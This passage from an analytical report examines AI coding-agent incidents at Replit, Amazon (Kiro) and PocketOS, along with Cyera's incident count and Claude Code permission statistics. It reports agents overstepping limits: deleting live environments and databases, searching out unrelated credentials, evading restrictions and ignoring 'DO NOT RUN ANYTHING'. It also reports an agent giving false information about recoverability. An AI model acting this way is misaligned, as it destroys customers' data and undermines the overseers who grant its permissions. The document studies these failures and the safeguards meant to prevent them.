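The deletion cost Replit little directly, because the data was recovered and the refund was small. If the company had a financial reason to hurry, it was the publicity. Reputation works as an incentive when customers hear about a failure and leave, or when a company acts because it expects them to leave. Few incidents give reputation a better chance to matter, because Lemkin had a large audience of people who buy and sell software, the failure was easy to understand, and the chief executive confirmed it.

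Yet Replit kept growing. The table uses annual recurring revenue, which projects the current rate of subscription income over a year. The estimates come from the research firm Sacra, in its *Replit at $106M ARR* and Asplund's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY*. The September revenue is Replit's own figure, as reported in ABC Money's *Series D Funding Rockets Replit To $9B In Six Months* (2026). The valuations come from SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) and SQ Magazine, and the latest user count comes from Bowden's *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* (2026).

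| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Users | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $106 million (estimate) | 40 million | $1.16 billion |
| September 2025 | $150 million | no figure | $3 billion |
| October 2025 | $253 million (estimate) | no figure | $3 billion |
| March 2026 | not disclosed | 50 million | $9 billion |

Newer revenue figures are mostly targets. In March 2026 Replit said it was on track for $1 billion by the end of the year (Bacudo, 2026, *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation*). At a conference in October 2026 Masad declined to give a current figure (Cadena 3, *Replit deja de colaborar con Anthropic*).

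The user count is weak evidence of trust. Sacra counted only 175,000 paying customers among the 40 million users, and free users with unfinished experiments have little to lose from a deletion. The valuation is better evidence, though not decisive. Sacra reported in the summer of 2025 that Replit was already raising money at $3 billion, and the round closed at that price in September. Either the incident didn't bother the investors enough to lower the price, or they had agreed on the price too early for the incident to affect it.

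Revenue growth can also hide a loss of customers, because nobody knows how fast Replit would have grown without the incident. By Sacra's estimates, revenue rose from $16 million at the end of 2024 to $106 million in June 2025, or about 37% a month, and then by about 24% a month over the next four months. At the earlier pace it would have reached roughly $370 million in October, some $120 million more than Sacra's estimate. That gap is large enough that a sizeable loss of customers could have gone unnoticed, though the slowdown itself shouldn't be blamed on the incident, since fast-growing companies nearly always slow down in percentage terms and Replit was adding more dollars each month than before.

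Growth also doesn't show what customers thought. Many may not have cared, because they were building prototypes with no valuable data. Others may have trusted the new safeguards. Many may never have heard of Lemkin, because well over half of the revenue Sacra estimated for October was new since June, and some of it must have come from people who signed up after the news had faded. Figures on how many customers with live databases cancelled in July and August 2025 would help distinguish between these explanations.

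Lemkin's anger did not stop him from using Replit. He wrote that he would never trust it again, according to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), but he was back on the platform on July 19. He had put more than 100 hours into the app, and switching might not have solved his problem because, according to SaaStr's account, all vibe coding platforms have trouble enforcing a freeze.

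Large companies may be more demanding. Masad said in October 2026 that contracts with them had grown from 2% of revenue the year before to about 15%. He also said that agents need sandboxing, error recovery and authorisation, among other things, before anyone can deploy them safely. He evidently expects safety to help sell the product, but the growth in large contracts could equally be the result of a bigger sales team.

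Replit's continued growth is therefore compatible with reputation having worked. Replit may have repaired its product quickly because it feared losing customers, and its revenue may have kept rising because the repair reassured them. But the same fear had not led Replit to separate the databases beforehand, when customers were already asking for it, and this is harder to reconcile with the reputation argument. A rival deciding whether to delay a launch for a similar safeguard could look at Replit's next two funding rounds and reasonably decide to launch first and add it later.

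## Amazon: an outage after an agent's change, and new review rules

In December 2025 a coding agent disrupted part of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Amazon had built the agent, its own engineers were running it, and it owned the system that broke, whereas the records in the database that Replit's agent deleted belonged to a customer. If the prospect of losing money makes companies careful, Amazon should have been careful with this agent.

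### The Kiro outage

The agent was Kiro, which Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to other companies. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 20, 2026), AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the machines, settings and software the system ran on. A 13-hour interruption followed. Engineers often rebuild test environments from scratch, but rebuilding a live system cuts customers off until the rebuild is finished.

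The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. The disruption did not affect customers' own websites and databases. Amazon says it affected only Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times the affected area was in mainland China. The newspaper contrasted the disruption with a far more serious 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that took ChatGPT and other services offline.

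Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval for the change, as they normally would have. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two outages in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, the assistant whose editor extension an attacker tampered with in July 2025.

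### Misconfigured access or AI?

Amazon publicly blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. GeekWire called the public rebuttal unusually pointed. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

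In its rebuttal, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours, although it called the interruption brief. Amazon and the employees mostly disagree about what to call the cause, and each side has a reason to prefer its own version. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather customers didn't think it was dangerous. The employees spoke anonymously, and some at the company were sceptical of the tools and of the drive to adopt them.

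The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but doesn't explain why Kiro tried to. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, but would probably have known that customers were using it. An agent may not know this, so a role that is safe enough for an engineer may be too broad for an agent. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The Financial Times reported no figures to support this. Comparing error rates for similar changes made with and without agents would be more informative than either side's description of one outage.

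It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion in a permission prompt. If Kiro's default setting was on, someone presumably did, perhaps without reading the prompt closely. But the senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests that the command ran unreviewed.

Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times had quoted the company as saying that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Most likely, a second incident happened somewhere customers wouldn't notice it.

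After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training. When the Financial Times published its story, Amazon said these measures were already in place. AWS therefore seems to have acted before the outage became public, though perhaps not before reporters began asking about it. Replit announced its main repairs only after a customer complained to a large audience, so the Amazon case is better evidence that a company will respond to its own losses.

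The loss was tiny, but a company applying the earlier rule for when review is worth its cost also has to consider what the same mistake could cost elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 out of 100 such mistakes cost $10,000 each in staff time, and one takes down a major service and costs $50 million. The average mistake then costs about $510,000, so review can be worth paying for even though nearly every outage is trivial.

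### The retail outages of March 2026

A much more expensive failure followed on March 5, 2026, when Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices and account details. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". It was one of four highest-severity incidents in a single week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon lost sales, although some shoppers will have come back later. Independent sellers on the site lost sales too, so even here Amazon didn't bear the whole loss.

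Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a weekly operations meeting that was normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a lot at once. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the trend's features and said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. Before the meeting on March 10, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw both versions.

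The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to keep an embarrassing sentence from leaking. The first version at least shows that someone preparing the meeting thought AI-assisted changes were part of the problem.

Amazon published a second rebuttal on March 11, according to Quinn (2026) in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. Amazon didn't identify the incident, so it may or may not have been the six-hour outage. The rebuttal and the briefing note could both be accurate, because Amazon's count covers about a week, while the note described a trend that, according to Roytburg,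 went back to the third quarter of 2025.

If Amazon's account is right, the AI gave advice and an engineer decided whether to act on it, so this was not a case of an AI acting without human review. Karnofsky's commenter proposed a similar arrangement in 2023. The arrangement failed here, presumably because the engineer didn't know the wiki page was out of date. A second reviewer who trusted the same page might have approved the change too.

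### Which changes need approval

The most widely repeated claim about the briefing note was that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). In its rebuttal, the company also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

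Amazon did tighten its rules in another way, if internal documents described in the press are genuine. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, says the company announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says these systems include ordering and payments, and that Amazon wanted to add "controlled friction" while it strengthened longer-term safeguards.

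The reset can be consistent with Amazon's denial, because the reported rule depends on which system is being changed, not on whether AI helped. Under such a rule, a handwritten change to the payments system needs two reviews, while an agent's change to a minor internal tool may not. This is probably a better rule than the one Amazon denied, because nobody has to decide whether a change counts as AI-assisted, and reviewers spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm.

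The 90 days, counted from the March meeting, ended in early June. Public reports don't show whether the two-review requirement continued after that. Amazon announced no end date for the separate AWS rule on production access.

### Pressure to use the tools

While these rules were slowing some changes, Amazon was urging engineers to use AI more. Employees told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank ranked people by how much they used AI, and some of them set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it. Heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* says employees created the leaderboard. Amazon closed it in May 2026.

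Amazon told staff that these rankings would not count in performance reviews, but Fortune reports that several employees worried managers watched them anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. An employee described to 404 Media cheating that followed managers' complaints about too little AI use. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* reports that some workers inflated their scores with MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code. None of the reports links MeshClaw to an outage, but giving such an agent unneeded work wastes money and adds risk.

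Job cuts may have made careful review harder. Amazon eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that because of the cuts, they had to handle more incidents that needed a rapid response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

An engineer could see the pressure to use AI far more easily than the pressure to prevent outages, because low AI use showed up on a dashboard within days, while a careful review that prevented an outage produced nothing to measure. The company as a whole would gain from the review, but an individual engineer might gain more from a higher AI usage score. An incentive for the company is therefore not automatically an incentive for the person running the agent.

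Amazon has since changed what it measures. In May it switched from counting tokens, the units of text a model processes, to counting "normalised deployments", according to LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*. The new measure discourages pointless tasks but still rewards putting changes into use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that new guidelines for engineers, issued on October 27, call token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures and warn against making them targets. Under the guidelines, engineers who find that AI doesn't help with a task should document why, which the guidelines call "a finding, not a failing". Managers may still use the figures, and the guidelines encourage them to look at both their heaviest and lightest AI users. The stated reasons for the change are cost, complexity and quality of work. As reported, the guidelines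 set no new rule about who must approve an agent's actions.

### More agents, with checks closer to release

Amazon did not cut back on agents after the outages. The October guidelines say AI will be "at the center of software engineering practice", however that practice changes. At a 2026 conference, Clare Liguori, a senior AWS engineer who works mostly on Kiro, described what Amazon calls frontier development. Engineers write perhaps 1–2% of their code themselves, agents write the rest, and people intervene infrequently, according to AI Engineer. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that one AWS team went from the idea for an open-source AI model to its public launch in under a week.

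At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS also announced a product that lets a whole team share a set of long-running Kiro agents. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* reports a speaker's claim that teams that changed how they worked slowed down at first, then reached a median fourfold improvement in speed. He also said dozens of teams were releasing code at least ten times faster than in 2025. He gave few details of the study, and frequent releases aren't necessarily useful. But if people intervene rarely while agents write nearly all the code, the number of commands that run unreviewed inside Amazon has almost certainly grown. The checks Amazon added apply mostly later, when a change is about to reach a production system.

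Review at that point can also fall behind. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the bad changes they see. Adding a second reviewer halves the number that get through. But if the team also releases four times as many changes, twice as many bad ones reach customers as before, and the reviewers have eight times as much work in total.

That arithmetic gives Amazon a reason to automate some of the checking, and it has begun to. Project C2, a tool it previewed at re:Invent, uses agents and automated reasoning to compare code with a formal description of what the code should do. The agents then write tests to demonstrate any bugs they find. AWS says the tool found nearly 800 reproducible bugs, some of which could destroy data, in 22 open-source databases and storage systems. But the Kiro outage reportedly came from an agent with permission to delete a live environment, and searching code for bugs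 wouldn't have removed that permission.

At the same event Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, told developers to contain their agents and verify the actions they propose. According to MarketBeat, she described an AWS experiment in which an agent tried to get around restrictions to obtain a software package so it could finish building a program.

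## PocketOS: a deleted database, with responsibility split among four companies

In April 2026, an AI agent run by PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, deleted the company's database. Four companies had a role in the incident, whereas Amazon had built Kiro, run it and owned the system it broke. PocketOS ran the agent through Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the database and carried out the deletion.

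### One request, nine seconds

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system PocketOS used to test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage unit that holds a database.

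To do this, the agent needed an API token, a key that lets a program send requests to a service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but Railway accepted it for every other operation too.

The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's servers checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume at once. This also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

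The request didn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or production. A person who saw it in a permission prompt would have noticed the word "Delete" and might have asked why a staging task needed it, but would have had to look up the volume's ID to learn that customers depended on it. Crane doesn't mention a prompt from Cursor before the command ran, but he also doesn't say which approval setting he was using.

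When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent composed this explanation afterwards, as the Replit agent did when it said it had panicked, but it fits the events. If the explanation is right, the agent was overeager in looking for a token nobody had given it and made an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect.

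The agent also wrote that it had broken its own rules. The rule it quoted forbids destructive Git commands, such as force pushes, unless the user asks for them, and doesn't mention databases or hosting services. A broader rule might have helped, but it would still have been only an instruction in the prompt, which the agent could ignore. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement has to come from the services agents connect to.

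### The date and the recovery

Crane was there, so his date for the deletion, Friday, April 24, is more reliable than those in two other sources. He wrote on Saturday, April 25, that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and elsewhere in the post he called April 23 the day before the incident. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Sunday as the day after the incident, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date April 27.

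Reports also disagree about how much data came back. When Crane wrote his post, he believed three months of records were gone. For more than 30 hours, Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover them, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. He then heard from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Libertatea's *Un agent AI a șters în 9 secunde toată baza de date* quotes Crane's next announcement, "They have recovered the data (thank God!)". Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer is "back up with all their data".

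OECD's AI-generated summary nevertheless lists significant data loss, and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained after the recovery. Both may have relied on Crane's first post. Crane and Railway had been arguing in public, and neither had an obvious reason to help the other by exaggerating the recovery, so their agreement about it is stronger evidence than these two reports.

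Both men say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper stepping in on Sunday. That was about two days after the deletion. Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and that Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Railway restored the data from what it calls disaster backups, copies it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Railway had told customers in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all the volume's backups, and after the deletion the backups appeared unavailable in its dashboard, so Crane had good reason to think the data was lost. A Replit customer also believed his data was gone when it could be recovered, but in that case the false information came from the agent.

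### Saturday at the rental counters

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Three months of reservations and new customer accounts were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some firms had used PocketOS for five years, and others had joined within the previous 90 days. The newest firms were missing from the restored database but still existed in Stripe, the payment service, which kept billing them.

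This resembles the earlier example of a booking company whose agent deletes restaurant reservations. Crane describes the rental firms as small businesses that did not know such a failure was possible. They had chosen PocketOS, but not Cursor, Opus 4.6 or Railway, and the people collecting cars had probably never heard of any of the four companies.

The recovery on Sunday restored most of the lost data, but too late to help Saturday's customers. PocketOS presumably then had to combine the recovered records with whatever the rental firms had entered since the deletion. Crane gives no figure in his post for the cost to the firms or to PocketOS. He had contacted lawyers before the data was recovered.

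### Four places to prevent the loss

Any one of the four companies could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless.

| Company | What it controlled | A change that would have prevented the loss | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Where it kept its keys and its own backups | Storing the token where the agent could not read it | Crane's post describes repairs to the data but no change to how the company stores keys |
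| Cursor | Permission prompts and the sandbox | Blocking all requests to Railway until a person approved them, provided the person refused this one | A classifier that reviews riskier actions |
| Anthropic | How the model was trained to behave | Training that reliably made the model ask before deleting anything | Better results for a newer model in tests of destructive behaviour, with no announced link to PocketOS |
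| Railway | What tokens could do and how deletion worked | A 48-hour delay before deletion took effect | Exactly that delay |

Railway's fix was probably the easiest. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups. Cooper told ABC News that the company was already developing such improvements before the incident. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts relied on the old behaviour, which may be one reason Railway had not added the delay sooner.

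Crane and Railway disagreed more about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token hadn't made the right choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works but apparently not what it can do there, so a project token made to manage production web addresses could presumably still delete the production database. According to Crane, customers had spent years asking for more limited tokens. Some asked again after the incident in a forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and one customer in the thread had already added a second form of backup.

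Abdelwahab's claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is true of the immediate deletion of a volume, but an agent can also connect to a database and delete everything inside it without deleting the volume. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data this way asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards were for deleted volumes.

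PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He may not have intended to give it access, but an agent can use any token it finds. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticised PocketOS for storing the token that way. Crane says he would never have stored it there if Railway had warned him what it could do, which is plausible because it was created to manage web addresses. That doesn't explain why his newest backup outside Railway was three months old. Copying the database elsewhere every night would have limited the loss to a day's bookings.

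Crane pointed out that Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying production systems, and he listed earlier failures. He wrote that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in plan mode after an agent kept running commands although the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". About two months before the PocketOS incident, a user on Cursor's forum reported in *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation* that an agent had run `git reset` with no permission prompt, although no allow-rule covered the command. The user had selected a mode that runs commands automatically in a sandbox, so Cursor may have treated the sandbox as a substitute for the prompt, even though an agent that can edit a project in a sandbox can also discard work there.

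Cursor changed its approval system five weeks after the deletion, in version 3.6, which VibeCodeHQ dates to May 29. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands that match an allow-rule run immediately, and commands that can run in the sandbox run there. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI agent that allows the action, tells the first agent to try another approach, or asks the user. The sandbox or the classifier might have stopped the request to Railway.

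Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain the change by noting that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing too many. They also mention agents running near credentials and production systems, as at PocketOS, but that risk was well known, and the timing alone doesn't show that the incident prompted the change. Cursor says the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Those figures measure how rarely the system interrupts people, but judging its safety would require knowing how many dangerous actions it lets through. By June 23, Cursor's documentation presented the mode as the default and cautioned that neither the classifier nor the allow-rules were a hard security boundary, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

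Anthropic had already seen Opus 4.6 seek out credentials. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's report that the model showed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. In one case, according to The American Bazaar, it used someone else's GitHub token. The PocketOS agent did much the same thing with a more powerful token. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic acknowledged that "overly agentic behavior" had increased when the model operated a computer, but judged that this did not affect the decision to release it.

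Anthropic tests for this kind of damage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in Claude Code in which evaluators wrote the opening of the model's response. Opus 4.6 took destructive actions in 40–48% of these tests, and Mythos Preview in 18–25%. These rates are much higher than users would see because the tests deliberately put the model in a bad position, but the difference between the models suggests that training can reduce the behaviour. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had commented publicly on PocketOS when The Deep Dive published its report.

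### Why split control weakens the incentive

Suppose, using invented figures, that accidents of this kind cost $100,000 a year in total, and that any one of the four companies could prevent all of them by spending $30,000 a year. Each company bears $20,000 of the loss, and the rental firms and their customers bear the remaining $20,000. None of the four spends the $30,000, because it would save itself only $20,000, even though the net saving across everyone affected would be $70,000. A single company that bore the whole loss would spend the money, because it would keep that $70,000 saving.

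This gets worse when each company expects the others to be careful. If Cursor expects Railway's safeguards to stop nine accidents in ten, its own safeguard is worth only $2,000 a year to it, so it would skip even a $5,000 precaution. Railway may be making the same calculation about Cursor, and PocketOS about both. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

Contracts could shift the loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, but software suppliers commonly cap their liability. Blame is also harder to assign when each company can point to a change that another could have made. Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions, which puts most of the responsibility on PocketOS and its agent. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and wrote that he would deal with the model's responsibility separately.

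The calculation doesn't fully explain Railway's behaviour, because extending an existing delay was presumably cheap, and a cheap enough precaution is worth taking even for a company that bears a small share of the loss. More likely, the risk did not seem urgent until a customer described it to millions of people. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by April 30. In it, Crane called Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's. By April 30, Railway had made the repair that most directly answered the complaint. Public criticism can therefore get a company to act when its share of the direct cost does not, but it works best when people can identify the company and the company can easily fix the problem.

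O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* argues that AI amplifies existing weaknesses rather than causing them. A token with unrestricted permissions, immediate deletion and backups stored beside the original would be dangerous with a careless employee too. But when an ordinary script's credential fails, it stops with an error instead of searching unrelated files for another one. A key that was fairly safe in a forgotten file for years becomes dangerous when a company starts using a program that searches for keys.

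Crane did not give up on agents after the incident, or apparently on Railway. In his first post he suggested that readers reconsider using Railway, but after the recovery he wrote that he had always loved its service and wanted to help improve it. He told ABC News that he would use AI every day and that "you'd be stupid not to". Railway continued to encourage customers to connect agents to its service, though through a route with short-lived keys and a fixed set of tools. Cursor designed its new mode to let agents work longer with fewer prompts, so its users probably now examine fewer commands before they run. SpaceX had bought Cursor by late August, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026).

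### How typical is PocketOS?

Cyera, which sells data-security software, tried to count similar cases. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, research, the security press, and practitioners' reports and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed them by hand. They counted 344 verified incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

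The 188 cases are the roughly 2.6% of the original records that passed the researchers' filter, so that percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail. Manual review can establish that a report exists and fits the criteria, but often can't establish what happened on someone else's computer. Some reports are complaints that users posted on GitHub. One user wrote that Claude Code, told to close a single cryptocurrency position, had also moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, between the user's own accounts.

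Halamish and Tokarev sort the incidents into three main categories: 59 cases of poor access control or of agents getting around restrictions, 22 of exposed data or secrets, and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, 30 more than the 188 cases in the headline. Some incidents may belong to two categories, or the categories may include some of the other verified cases, but the article doesn't explain the difference. A later passage also gives the number of data cases as 18, not 22.

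The breakdown of real-world damage differs between the article's text and its chart.

| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data or code | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Deletion is the largest type in both versions, at about half of the damage, so this finding holds despite the discrepancy. According to Halamish and Tokarev, nearly all the deletions involved a coding agent with access to a shell or a code repository and no confirmation step before destructive commands. PocketOS is typical of reported cases in this respect. The count for financial harm nearly doubles from one version to the other, so it is too unreliable to use.

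The study also defines AI failures broadly. Its examples include robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a Sears chatbot whose customer records were exposed, apparently through a publicly accessible database. Such an exposure is serious, but it can happen without an agent choosing a harmful action.

Cyera benefits if businesses worry about these incidents. The article recommends requiring approval for irreversible actions and limiting agents to the permissions of the person they work for, and both would have helped PocketOS. It also recommends data-security controls for agents, of the kind Cyera sells. The claim that the recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases is Cyera's own judgement, and the article doesn't show how the researchers tested it.

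The researchers found 27 reported cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise starting in December. They attribute the rise to companies giving agents more freedom to act unattended. That may be right, but the number of reports would also rise if more people used agents at the same level of risk, or if journalists and users became more interested in reporting failures. The article doesn't measure use or permissions, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

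Public reports can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported or how many actions agents took without causing harm. If the 65 deletions in the text were the only ones, and agents took a billion actions in the same period, the rate would be about one deletion in 15 million actions. If only one deletion in 100 became public, the true rate would be about one in 154,000. In the earlier example, review is worth its cost only if at least one action in 160,000 causes harm, so it would clearly waste money at the first rate and be barely worthwhile at the second.

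Even the number of failures is uncertain, because some losses were recovered and others are disputed. The law professor William Baude recovered his lecture notes in autumn 2026, so a count of permanent losses would exclude his case. The deletion of a Swedish television edit that same autumn is disputed and can't be counted reliably without better evidence. One incident database could list PocketOS as a catastrophic loss and another could list it as a two-day outage.

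Companies that run agents can better measure how often agents misbehave, because their logs record harmless actions as well as harmful ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. That could still mean almost 100 attempts per million responses, though the figure includes attempts that did no damage.

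## Claude Code: from permission prompts to automated approval

Anthropic can measure how Claude Code users answer permission prompts. This gives it better data on how often people stop an agent in time than public reports of deleted databases, which don't show this. In 2026 it published some of these figures and used them to argue that the prompts protect people poorly. New Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode by default, so an automated classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions and a person rarely sees them first.

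### What people did with permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic had put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

People could approve 97% of commands and still be reviewing them carefully, because most proposed commands are harmless. If only one in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Approval rates for plans are not directly comparable, because people reject plans for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they step in when an agent misreads the task, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A misreading is usually easier to see in a plan than in a single command.

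In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets Claude Code run matching commands without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any Python program. A Python program can delete files or contact a server, so such a rule permits nearly everything. These figures appear to be shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

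A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some may have run inside a container where the agent could do little harm, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. It also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes people who only stopped Claude Code from asking about a command such as `npm test`.

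People report the same drift. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests become more frequent.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In the survey, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without looking closely. So did 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause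 physical, medical or operational harm also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who give agents more freedom compensate with other safeguards. They compared the autonomy developers granted in different activities with the safeguards they used, and none of the 110 comparisons showed a significant link. Some of these developers may be watching the agent's output and interrupting it when necessary, as 57% of the whole sample said they did.

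The sample is rough. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid panel and kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding most of the rest because the respondents finished too quickly. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining respondents lived in the United States. Approving a routine action without a close look can also be sensible, so these percentages measure respondents' habits rather than how often they made mistakes.

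### Shared instructions not to ask

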